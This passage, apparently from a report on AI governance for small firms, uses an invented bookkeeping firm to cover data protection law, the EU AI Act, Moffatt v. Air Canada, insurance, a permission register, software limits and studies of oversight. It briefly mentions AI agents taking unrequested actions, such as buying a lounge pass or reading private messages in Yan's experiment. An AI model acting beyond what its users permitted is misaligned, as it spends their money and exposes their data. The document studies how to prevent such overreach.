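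TechRadar doesn't give the survey's sample or sponsor. It is probably describing Startups.co.uk and Sage's survey of more than 400 UK startup leaders, which also asked about sharing sensitive information. *Business founders don't trust AI, yet half are leaking sensitive data anyway* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes that survey but doesn't mention the 25% figure. Sage has an interest in the finding because it markets its own AI as a "glass box" whose workings finance teams can see (*Out of the black box*, 2026).

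The result is also only indirect evidence that owners have lost track of their tools. Even experts can't fully explain why a language model produced a particular sentence, so a well-informed founder might admit to some difficulty explaining a tool's output. Another founder might easily show an investor which invoice a figure came from, yet not know that the agent can delete the invoice. The survey found that 83% of leaders felt overwhelmed by the number of AI options, and O'Sullivan says many end up with whatever is available. Those owners probably haven't compared what different tools can do.

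TechRadar's *Over half of UK businesses have no idea* reports on a survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists. In the survey, 59% of UK businesses didn't know how quickly they could stop an AI system in a crisis, and only 21% were confident they could do so within half an hour. One in five respondents didn't know who would be responsible if AI failed. The article doesn't give firm sizes. If ISACA surveyed its own members, the sample probably leans towards larger firms, since few small ones employ an IT auditor.

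Neither survey compared owners' answers with their settings. A researcher could ask an owner to list everything that can send messages in the firm's name, then go through the accounts with the IT supplier and count what the owner missed.

### When unwritten rules are enough

The owner of a five-person firm that shares one room may not need written rules. If he hears a clerk mention that she has uploaded a ledger, he can tell her not to do it again, and the other three will hear him. A written rule would take longer and might be out of date within months. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to tell each other something. Five people make ten pairs, but the twelve at the bookkeeping firm make 66, so word of mouth is much more likely to miss someone there.

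Businesses seem to take precautions before they formalise them. The Australian Government's *AI adoption insights* (2026) reports that about half of the businesses using AI checked its outputs before they affected customers, but far fewer had formal processes for customers to raise concerns.

Informal control depends on the owner noticing things, so it fails when AI tools are used where he can't see them. He probably won't notice a clerk using a personal AI account on her phone, or an agent that runs before the office opens. A firm of five people with an overnight agent may therefore need written rules more than a firm of twelve that only uses a chatbot. Watching people and tools at work also shows him only what they do, so he can't tell whether an agent that has never opened the payroll folder is able to open it.

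The Small Business Commissioner's *Delete, automate, delegate* reports that small businesses spend an average of 86 hours a year chasing debt, so an owner has good reason to hand the job to an AI agent. But if he then spends a fortnight in hospital, the agent keeps sending reminders at 6 a.m., and his four colleagues can't stop it until they find out whose account it runs under.

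## What the law, insurers and customers hold the firm to

The owner of the hypothetical bookkeeping firm never decided that an AI tool should read payroll files, but the firm still has legal duties over them. Most of those duties depend on what happens to the data or what the firm tells a client, largely regardless of whether anybody planned it. Suppose the firm is in the UK and has a few clients in Ireland, so both British and EU rules matter to it.

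### Who answers for a clerk's private account

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving. Both versions distinguish a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles data for a controller. The bookkeeping firm is the controller of its own staff records. For payroll, it normally acts as a processor for its clients, who are the controllers of their employees' data.

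A payroll clerk who pastes a salary into her own chatbot account to get a payslip right is still doing the firm's work, so the firm normally remains responsible for the data even if it didn't know about the account. The firm might not be responsible if she took the data for her own ends. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who had leaked the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a grudge.

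Banning private accounts helps, but it may not fully protect a firm from liability. In April 2024, in a case against the German legal publisher juris, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a data controller can't escape liability merely by showing that someone under its authority disobeyed instructions. That August, the Dutch data protection authority described a case in which a GP practice employee had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot, against the practice's rules. The authority treated it as a data breach.

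A controller must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to harm the people concerned. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. So if an owner finds out that a clerk uploaded a client's salary spreadsheet to her personal account, he probably has to tell the client.

### Contracts, risk assessments and records

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a controller needs a written contract with each processor. The processor must agree to follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data secure, and delete or return it when the service ends. AI vendors usually include such a contract with business plans but not with personal accounts.

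Because the bookkeeping firm is a processor for payroll, it also needs its clients' written authorisation before it passes their data to another processor, such as an AI company. A client can give general authorisation, but the firm must then tell the client about each new processor so that the client can object. The IT supplier connected the assistant to the whole shared drive in a few minutes. The firm should first have checked up to 150 contracts and probably written to the clients.

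Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to assess the risks before it starts any processing that is likely to be high-risk, especially with new technology. Small firms have no exemption. Large-scale use of health data is one of the listed triggers, and the payroll folder contains notes on who is off sick. The GDPR gives no number for "large scale", though its preamble suggests that a single doctor's or lawyer's files don't qualify. The firm holds files on the employees of 150 businesses, which puts it somewhere above that level. For payroll, the clients must do the assessment and the firm must help, but a café with six staff won't know it has anything to assess unless the firm tells it.

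Organisations with fewer than 250 staff don't have to keep a written record of how they process personal data, unless the processing is more than occasional, involves sensitive data such as health data, or is likely to put people at risk. The bookkeeping firm runs payroll every month, so it still has to keep a record for payroll.

The EU may loosen some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a wider package on digital law. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, reports that disagreement delayed a Council vote due on 29 June. The AI part of the package took effect in late July. A later briefing from the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, described the GDPR amendments as still under negotiation.

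The UK has already changed its data protection law. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the core reforms came into force on 5 February 2026, and new rules on handling complaints followed on 19 June. Organisations must now give people a way to complain and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. If a client's employee complains that the firm put his sick notes into a chatbot, the firm has to be able to find out whether it did.

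### Decisions made without a person

Suppose the bookkeeping firm advertises for a payroll clerk, gets 80 applications, and uses a tool that rejects 60 of them. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

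The UK now allows more automated decision-making. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Rejected applicants must be able to learabout the decision, comment on it, contest it and have a person review it. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on health and other sensitive data. The new rules apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026.

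The definition of an automated decision matters more to a small firm than the list of safeguards. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* explains that a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. An owner who clicks "reject all" without opening an application probably doesn't meet that standard, so the applicants would be entitled to safeguards that he doesn't know he owes them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on these rules. Its consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

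### What the AI Act asks of a firm that only uses AI

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. It calls a business that uses a system a deployer. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a deployer as anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. The Act also covers deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, so the firm could be covered because of its letters to Irish clients.

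It is debatable whether a clerk's secret use of a chatbot takes place "under the authority" of a firm that never approved it. The definition doesn't mention approval, and the exception for personal use wouldn't cover someone working on a client's payroll. An owner who knew about the use and said nothing would have a weaker case that it fell outside the firm's authority than one who didn't know.

| Duty of a firm that uses AI | Applies from | In the bookkeeping firm |
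|---|---|---|
| Don't use AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 | Software that listens to clerks' calls for signs of boredom |
| Take measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, reworded from 27 July 2026 | Showing bookkeepers which payroll questions the chatbot gets wrong |
| Label deepfakes, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest and has had no human editorial control | 2 August 2026 | Rarely relevant, since payment reminders don't inform the public |
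| Oversee high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment | 2 December 2027 | A tool that ranks job applicants |

The last date was originally 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

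The AI Omnibus also weakened the literacy duty. Firms previously had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. One reason given in the preamble is the burden on smaller enterprises. But the duty still applies to firms of any size, and it covers other people who operate AI on the firm's behalf, which seems to include a freelancer who does tax returns in January.

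It is unclear how little a firm could do and still satisfy the new wording. In 2025 the European Commission's *EU Commission AI Literacy Questions and Answers* warned that asking staff to read a tool's instructions might not be enough. That warning was about the earlier, stricter wording, so it may carry less weight now. The Commission has to publish practical examples for firms to follow, and it already had a collection of more than 40 literacy initiatives, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. National authorities were due to start supervising the duty on 3 August 2026, according to Covington's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, which predates the AI Omnibus.

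Using AI in recruitment will bring much heavier duties. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 26*, a firm that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. The firm must also tell its workers when it uses such a system at work, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. In a twelve-person firm, the overseer is likely to be the owner, who bought the tool to avoid reading 80 applications.

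An owner who ranks applicants with an ordinary chatbot could have more duties than one who buys a recruitment tool. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, someone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. It's unclear whether typing "rank these applicants" changes a chatbot's intended purpose. If it does, the firm would take on duties designed for software companies, including running a quality management system. The AI Omnibus lets all SMEs use a simplified version, where previously only micro firms could.

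That simplification does not help a firm that stays a deployer. Apart from the delay and the softer literacy duty, such a firm mostly gets lenience on penalties. National authorities must consider an SME's economic viability when they set penalties. The maximum fine for breaching a high-risk deployer's duties is €15 million or 3% of yearly turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs. A firm with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk at most €30,000.

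### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two flights and applied six days later, but Air Canada refused because its policy, which the chatbot's answer had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

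The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. In Canadian law, Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- That reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid C$979.48, so Air Canada owed him the difference of C$650.88. Interest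 and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The ruling is a modest precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it low-level and rather superficially analysed. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the case doesn't settle whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it. The airline also didn't explain how its chatbot worked. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before ChatGPT came out, and it may well have given prewritten answers. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

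The reasoning would fit a client of the bookkeeping firm who pays a penalty because the assistant gave him the wrong VAT deadline. He has a stronger case than Moffatt in one respect, since he pays the firm for its expertise. A debtor who gets a threatening reminder for an invoice he has already paid isn't the firm's customer, so he might have to rely on other law, such as the rules on harassment or defamation.

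Moffatt's case was about something a chatbot said, but an agent can also take actions. Two weeks later, a German regional court ruled on a case closer to that situation. A business information website had wrongly published that a company faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets. The website's operator argued that its software had done this without human involvement. The court in Kiel held the operator responsible because it had chosen to use the software. On that reasoning, the owner of the bookkeeping firm would be responsible for the reminders that go out at 6 a.m., whether or not he read them.

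### Professional confidentiality

Lawyers and accountants owe their clients confidentiality as well as data protection. A client's plan to sell his company may contain no personal data, but his accountant still can't pass it on. Solicitors in England and Wales must keep a client's affairs confidential unless the client consents or the law requires or permits disclosure. Chartered accountants have a similar duty under their code of ethics, and both duties apply to practices of any size.

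Using an AI company's service isn't necessarily a breach of client confidentiality. Practices have kept client files with outside mail and storage companies for years, relying on contracts that bind those companies to secrecy. A business AI plan with similar terms looks much the same. Using a personal account whose provider may train on the chats is harder to defend.

In a July 2024 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association said that a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before putting the client's confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what people enter. A standard paragraph in the engagement letter isn't enough. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules. Under US criminal law, a tax preparer who knowingly or recklessly discloses a customer's tax return information without consent or a legal exception can go to prison for up to a year.

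### American rules and their size thresholds

A twelve-person firm in the US would be exempt from some rules because of its size. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, covers only employers with 15 or more staff. Illinois law, however, applies to employers with as few as one employee. Since 1 January 2026, it has prohibited them from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and has required them to tell people when they use AI for such decisions.

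Tax preparation firms count as financial institutions under the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, which requires them to protect customers' financial information. A firm with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers doesn't need a written risk assessment or an incident response plan, but it still needs a written security programme, limits on who can access the information, and oversight of its service providers. An AI assistant connected to every customer's tax return could be a problem under both the access and oversight requirements.

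### Insurance

The Insurance Act 2015 requires an owner who buys business insurance in the UK to describe the firm's risks fairly. He must disclose important facts that he knows or that a reasonable search would reveal. The firm's use of an AI agent to write to strangers in its name could well be such a fact, particularly if the insurer asks about AI. Asking everyone in a firm of twelve which tools they use takes an afternoon, so the owner would struggle to argue that a reasonable search wouldn't have found the agent.

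Even an honest omission can reduce or eliminate a payout, depending on what the insurer would have done had it known about the AI agent. If it would have charged more, it may reduce the payment in proportion. For example, if the owner paid £1,000 for a policy that would have cost £1,250, the insurer has to pay only 80% of a claim, or £40,000 of a £50,000 loss. If it would have excluded AI, it may treat the policy as though it had contained that exclusion from the start. If it would have refused to insure the firm at all, it can reject the claim and return the premium.

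In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts policy terms for much of the American insurance market, introduced optional standard clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The existence of these clauses doesn't show how many small firms have them in their policies. General liability insurance typically covers injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation, while a wrong tax figure falls under professional indemnity insurance. The bookkeeping firm's owner would have to read both policies.

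### Questions from larger customers

The GDPR gives clients a reason to question the bookkeeping firm, because a client, as data controller, may use the firm as a processor only if it offers sufficient guarantees of protecting the data. A client with 200 employees might ask which AI tools touch its payroll, whether their makers train on the data, where they store it, and whether a person checks the results. The owner could answer the first question wrongly in good faith. If the client signs a contract because of that answer, the firm may be liable for a misstatement as well as for whatever the tool did.

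Many small firms probably never face such questions, since most businesses, even large ones, don't formally review their suppliers. A firm whose clients are mostly cafés and builders could go years without seeing a questionnaire, then get one with 100 questions from the first large client it tries to win.

### Does enforcement reach small firms?

A business doesn't need to be large, or to have sold or misused any data, to receive a substantial fine under data protection law. In a case unrelated to AI, the ICO fined Doorstep Dispensaree, a London pharmacy that supplied care homes, £275,000 in December 2019 for leaving documents with patients' details in unlocked containers. A tribunal later cut the fine to £92,000, partly because there were far fewer documents than the ICO had thought.

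The clearest record of penalties for AI errors is in the courts, where judges have fined lawyers over fabricated citations. Most of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample of court cases were small. A judge can check a citation in minutes, while a regulator would have to learn that a clerk had used a chatbot before it could investigate.

The AI Act is too new to have much of an enforcement record. According to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission confirmed on 31 July 2026 that it would start enforcing the Act's rules on 2 August, and the recruitment duties don't apply for another year. Most deployers will answer to national authorities, which will have many larger targets. A small firm is probably more likely to face a complaint first from a client or an employee whose pay was wrong.

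## Ways to make the decisions explicit, and whether they work

The owner of the bookkeeping firm has to find out what the firm's AI tools do before he can answer a large client's questionnaire truthfully. He could decide at the same time what they should do. The procedure below covers both. Some of its parts have supporting evidence, mostly from experiments on people outside small firms, but no study has tested the whole procedure.

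### A procedure for a small firm

1. List the tools and connectors. The owner asks each person what they use, including on their own phones, and promises that nobody will get into trouble for answering. The IT supplier separately lists every app that can reach the mailboxes, the shared drive and the accounting software. Staff know about the private accounts, and the settings reveal the forgotten connections.
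2. Sort the firm's data into three classes. Ordinary data would harm nobody if it leaked, such as a letter template. Client data includes invoices and routine correspondence. Restricted data includes salaries, bank details, health notes and passwords. A mixed document belongs in the strictest class that applies to any part of it.
3. Sort actions by whether the firm can undo them. It can throw away a draft. It can reverse a ledger entry with some effort. It can't take back an email, a payment or a tax return.
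4. Name who may approve what. A senior bookkeeper may approve a new use of client data. Only the owner may approve access to restricted data or an action that the firm can't undo. Anybody may switch a tool off.
5. State who checks which outputs, and when. "The bookkeepers keep an eye on it" is not enough.
6. Give every permission an end date.

If a permission has an end date and everyone forgets about it, the tool loses access, a task fails, and somebody complains. The date works best if the software enforces it, but a calendar reminder is better than nothing. Renewal can become a formality too, so whoever renews a permission should have to say what the firm used it for.

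### The register

The results fit on one page. The invented firm's register might look like this in January.

| Tool | Data it may read | What it may do | Who checks | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a business plan | Ordinary data, and client data without names | Answer and draft | The person who asked, before using the answer | 30 June |
| Assistant in the office software | Ordinary and client data | Summarise and draft, but not send | The sender, for any draft with a sum or a deadline | 30 June |
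| Search of the shared drive | Client folders only | Find files and answer from them | The IT supplier, who tests each month that it can't open payroll | 30 June |
| Invoice reminder agent | A daily list of overdue invoices | Send reminders up to £200, ten a day, and draft the rest | A senior bookkeeper, who reads every draft over £200 and ten sent reminders a month | 31 March |
| Payroll assistant | Restricted data of clients who have authorised it | Prepare changes, but not apply them | A second payroll clerk, for every change | 31 March |
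| AI notetaker in client calls | None | Nothing | Whoever hosts the call | 30 June |
| Freelancer's own AI assistant | None of the firm's files | Nothing | The owner, who asks her before she starts | 31 January |

The owner approved every row, so the page needs only one signature and date. The last two rows are refusals, which belong in the register because a newcomer who finds no entry for notetakers might assume they are allowed.

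On invented but fairly cautious figures, the register takes about three working days to set up.

| Task | Staff hours | IT supplier's hours |
|---|---|---|
| The owner talks to 11 people for 15 minutes each | 5.5 | |
| List connectors and their settings | | 3 |
| The owner and a payroll clerk sort data and actions and fill in the page | 4 | |
| Change the settings and test them | | 4 |
| Explain the register to all twelve people in half an hour | 6 | |
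| Total | 15.5 | 7 |

A review every three months might take the owner and the supplier an hour each. That does not include writing to clients for their authorisation, which data protection law may require and which could take longer than everything else.

### Limits that belong in software

If breaking a limit would expose restricted data or do something the firm can't undo, the firm should build that limit into the software, not just put it in a written instruction.

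| Limit | In the bookkeeping firm | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access token | The agent's token can read invoices but not delete them, and expires after 90 days | Chasing the wrong invoice |
| Read-only connector | The drive search can't send, change or delete anything | Repeating a salary in an answer |
| Separate backup | A copy of the ledgers sits under a login that no agent can use | Losing the work done since the last copy |
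| Spending or sending cap | The mail system stops the agent after ten messages a day | The first ten bad messages |
| Log | A record of each action goes where the agent can't alter it | Any mistake, though the firm can see whom to ring |

The cap matters most when one fault affects everything. If a bad import makes all 600 of the clients' customers look overdue, an agent without a cap could write to them all by morning, whereas the cap would limit it to ten.

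A backup has to be up to date and, unlike those at PocketOS, out of the agent's reach. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has long advised small firms to keep backups separate from their computers, so firms may already have this limit in place.

A log is of little use if it doesn't show whether an agent or a person took an action. In the paper that introduced the six levels of autonomy, Koch and Wellbrock advise against running an agent under a shared account or permanently under somebody's own login. They recommend giving each agent its own identity and credentials that the firm can revoke. They also cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's.

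Cheaper software plans often lack these settings, but a firm can limit access in other ways. If the accounting software only offers a token with full access, the supplier can export a list of overdue invoices each morning and let the agent read that instead. If the assistant can't exclude a folder, the supplier can move payroll to a separate drive that the assistant's account can't open.

The supplier should then test the limits. He could put a dummy file with an invented salary in the payroll folder and ask the assistant to find it. The test takes five minutes and would catch the payroll mismatch that nobody in the firm had noticed.

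### How many outputs to check

The owner could have someone read a random sample of the assistant's work to catch problems. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer spots 70% of the errors she reads. Her chance of catching an error in any one output is then 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014, and her chance of catching none in n outputs is (1 − 0.014)^n. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the chance of catching none has to fall to 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.986, or about 212.5. She has to read 213 outputs, which takes nearly 18 hours at five minutes each.

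| Outputs that are wrong | Errors the reviewer spots | Outputs to read for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 42 |
| 2% | 100% | 149 |
| 2% | 70% | 213 |
| 2% | 30% | 498 |
| 0.5% | 70% | 855 |

A small firm may not produce that many outputs in a month. If the assistant prepares 180 replies and 20 payroll changes, reading all 200 gives a 94% chance of catching at least one error, while reading a sample of 40 gives a 43% chance. A large company with 50,000 outputs a month could read 213 of them with little extra work.

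Sampling is therefore a poor main check for a small firm, which does better to decide what to check by how serious an error would be. This is why the register requires a second clerk to check every payroll change.

A small random sample is still useful for finding common errors. If an update makes the agent quote the wrong balance in a quarter of its reminders, a bookkeeper who notices 70% of the errors they read has an 85% chance of catching at least one by checking ten reminders.

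The 70% is itself a guess, which the firm could test with planted errors. In a small firm, this test gives only a rough estimate. If a clerk catches seven of ten planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed planted errors as a signal that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. Somebody also has to make sure that no planted error reaches a payslip.

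### An experiment with written permission rules

Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily make people safer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent. It is unusually relevant here because none of the 113 American participants worked in the software industry.

Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were required by the participant's goals and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI model had flagged, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each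 of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action (34 people) | A model screens actions (44) | Own standing rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

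People with their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Their adjusted blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of people with the screening model. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules led to fewer prompts but did not reliably save time.

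The main reason was that participants chose "ask" in 114 of 140 rules. With an "ask" rule, they decided nothing in advance, and they usually said yes when the prompt came. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt.

Some of those approvals may have been sensible. One unrequested action was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and all 31 people in the rules group who saw that prompt approved it. But the gap remains for the other six actions, where people with their own rules approved 61% of the prompts they saw, compared with 32% for people who were asked to approve every action.

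It is unclear why the people with written rules approved more. They saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask", so the two groups weren't answering quite the same questions. The rules may also have made them feel protected, but the study didn't test this. They reported about as much control as everyone else.

A few firmer rules would have blocked many more unrequested actions. Both actions that read private information were unrequested, so a rule of "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never". If the other 25 had too, and everything else had stayed the same, the group would have blocked 54% of unrequested actions, about the same share as the people with the screening model. The owner of the bookkeeping firm should therefore write "never" wherever he can, and recognize that "ask" only postpones the decision.

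The study is limited because it lasted about 11 minutes and no real money or data was at stake. Yan also added more people to the rules group after the original random assignment, though the result was similar without them. Participants wrote rules for themselves, whereas in the bookkeeping firm the owner writes them for a clerk, who may feel less free to approve an exception.

Yan also built a program in which a language model sorts an agent's tools into categories so that software can apply the rules. In a simulation, "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Removing the agent's access altogether is safer than relying on a model to recognise every forbidden action.

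### Making people think before they accept an answer

There is some evidence that people rely less on wrong answers if they have to think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment in which 199 people chose low-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in meals, with advice from a simulated AI. In some versions, participants had to decide before they saw the advice, wait for it, or click to ask for it. People in these versions followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation.

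The participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. If an owner introduced such a step, the staff who most needed it might be the first to skip it.

The bookkeeping firm could try this without new software. A payroll clerk could write down a rough estimate of the sick pay before she opens the assistant's answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of advance commitment, and also suggest asking reviewers at important moments what evidence would change their minds. They report no trial of either method. A clerk who has forgotten the sick-pay rule can't make a useful estimate, but she finds that out before she approves the figure.

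### Training

ASIS International reports that 58% of AI users in the CybSafe survey had received no training on AI's security or privacy risks. This figure doesn't show whether such training works.

The most encouraging evidence is a small experiment from before chatbots. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, but still did not always check it enough. The owner could do something similar in half an hour by giving his staff ten of the assistant's payroll answers, three of them wrong, and asking them to find the errors.

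General awareness training looks weaker. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran an eight-month trial of training against phishing emails with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Trained staff fell for simulated attacks only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. Spotting a wrong payslip is a different task, but it also requires attention during routine work, so a yearly lecture on responsible AI may have just as little effect.

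Zapier, which sells software that connects AI tools to other programs, claims in *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI* that training helps. Of the workers who felt fully confident about what they could share with AI, 82% had received formal training, compared with 46% of those who weren't very sure. This is only a correlation, and companies that train staff may also have clearer rules. Nobody tested whether the confident workers were right about what they could share.

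### Bans

Banning AI is at least an explicit decision, and it is easy to write down, but many people ignore bans. The headline finding of the same Zapier survey, which covered 1,005 American workers in May 2026, is that half had ignored their workplace's AI restrictions. That figure appears to add the 26% who used a personal device or account to reach a restricted tool to the 24% who tried another workaround. If some people did both, the true share is lower.

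This is a vendor's survey of workers at firms with at least 500 staff. All the firms paid for AI tools, so the workers were avoiding particular restrictions and not a complete ban. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* describes another survey, in which two thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned tools. Neither result shows that bans are useless, since a ban that half the staff ignore might still halve use, and neither survey compared companies that ban tools with similar companies that don't.

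The reasons people give are more useful to an owner. Among those who used personal accounts for work, 53% preferred their own tools, 39% said getting a tool from their employer was too slow or difficult, and 43% wanted to keep their use private. A twelve-person firm can fix the delay in an afternoon by paying for a business plan. The wish for privacy is harder to address, particularly if staff think the owner will conclude they have too little to do.

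A ban may work better in a small office because people see one another's screens, or it may work less well because nobody monitors the network. It is most useful if it is narrow and comes with an alternative, for example, "Don't put payroll data in personal accounts. Use the firm's chatbot, and take the names out."

### What vendors, IT suppliers and governments can do

Software companies could save small firms much of this work. If new connectors were read-only until somebody changed them, and permissions expired by default, a firm that never thought about the settings would still have some protection. Software companies could also include in small plans the folder and drive controls they now keep for large customers.

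Yan proposes that before people choose an "ask" rule, software should show them which actions the rule will send back to them. If a user keeps approving messages to one recipient, the software could suggest a rule covering only that recipient. For reversible actions, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel.

Software could also predict what a user would allow. Wu and colleagues built a model that matched people's choices about sharing their own data 85.1% of the time, so it would get about 15 in every 100 decisions wrong. That may be good enough for restaurant preferences, but a bookkeeping firm shouldn't use it to decide whether to share salaries. The model also predicts choices about people's own data, and the salaries a clerk handles are other people's.

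An IT supplier can do more for a particular firm. It could create one standard setup with sending switched off, use it for every client, and give each owner a quarterly list of connected apps. The cost per client would be much lower than if each firm worked this out alone. But one mistake in the setup would affect every client, and each would still have to tell the supplier which of its files are sensitive.

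The UK's Federation of Small Businesses (FSB) wants the government to require AI companies to publish standardised "model cards". Business News Wales describes these as a way for businesses to see how a provider uses their data and who is responsible when things go wrong. The federation also wants a government-backed certificate in responsible AI, vouchers to help firms adopt AI safely, and clearer guidance. *FSB Calls For AI "Model Cards" For Small Firms* (Clark, 2026) reports the federation's finding that 55% of small British businesses use AI, up from 20% in 2023. According to Caterer Licensee's *Trust Gap Threatens £42bn AI Opportunity, FSB says*, 92% worry about its risks, including 54% who mention inaccurate answers.

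The idea of a model card comes from a 2019 paper led by Margaret Mitchell. A one-page card would help the owner compare a personal plan with a business plan, which now means reading several pages of terms. But it would describe the product, not the firm's own settings, so it wouldn't show him that the assistant can open the payroll folder. The federation also says that deeper use of AI could add £42 billion a year to the British economy. National Technology News' *FSB says AI fears preventing small businesses from adding £42bn* notes that the figure rests on projections and assumptions about future use.

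Official guidance mostly matches the early steps of the procedure. Australia's *Guidance for AI Adoption*, published in October 2025, sets out six practices, including deciding who is accountable, testing and monitoring, and keeping human control. It has a shorter version for organisations that are just starting, and templates for an AI policy and a register. The UK's *AI Management Essentials* is a self-assessment questionnaire designed with smaller firms in mind. The draft released for consultation in late 2024 begins with a question about whether the firm keeps a record of its AI systems. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also calls for an inventory, and for ways to switch systems off. It is meant for organisations of any size but seems written for large ones.

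Of the three, the Australian guidance is the easiest for a twelve-person firm to use, because the owner can fill in a template instead of designing one. All three are based on principles, standards and consultation, not on trials in small firms. They are also general, so an owner would still need to ask the supplier what each connector can read.

### Two frameworks for small firms

Researchers have proposed frameworks specifically for smaller companies. *SME-TEAM* (Sarker, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) organises its framework around data, algorithms, human oversight and model architecture. Its seven layers run from ethical guidelines and data quality, through security and explainability, to human oversight and regular audits.

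Much of SME-TEAM assumes that the firm builds or adapts its own model. For instance, it recommends measuring a model's precision and recall and checking data for bias before development. A bookkeeping firm that rents a chatbot can't redesign the model's architecture. Sarker and colleagues acknowledge that many existing methods need more infrastructure and knowledge than small firms can maintain. The parts on human oversight and auditing are relevant, but they don't specify who in a twelve-person firm should do what.

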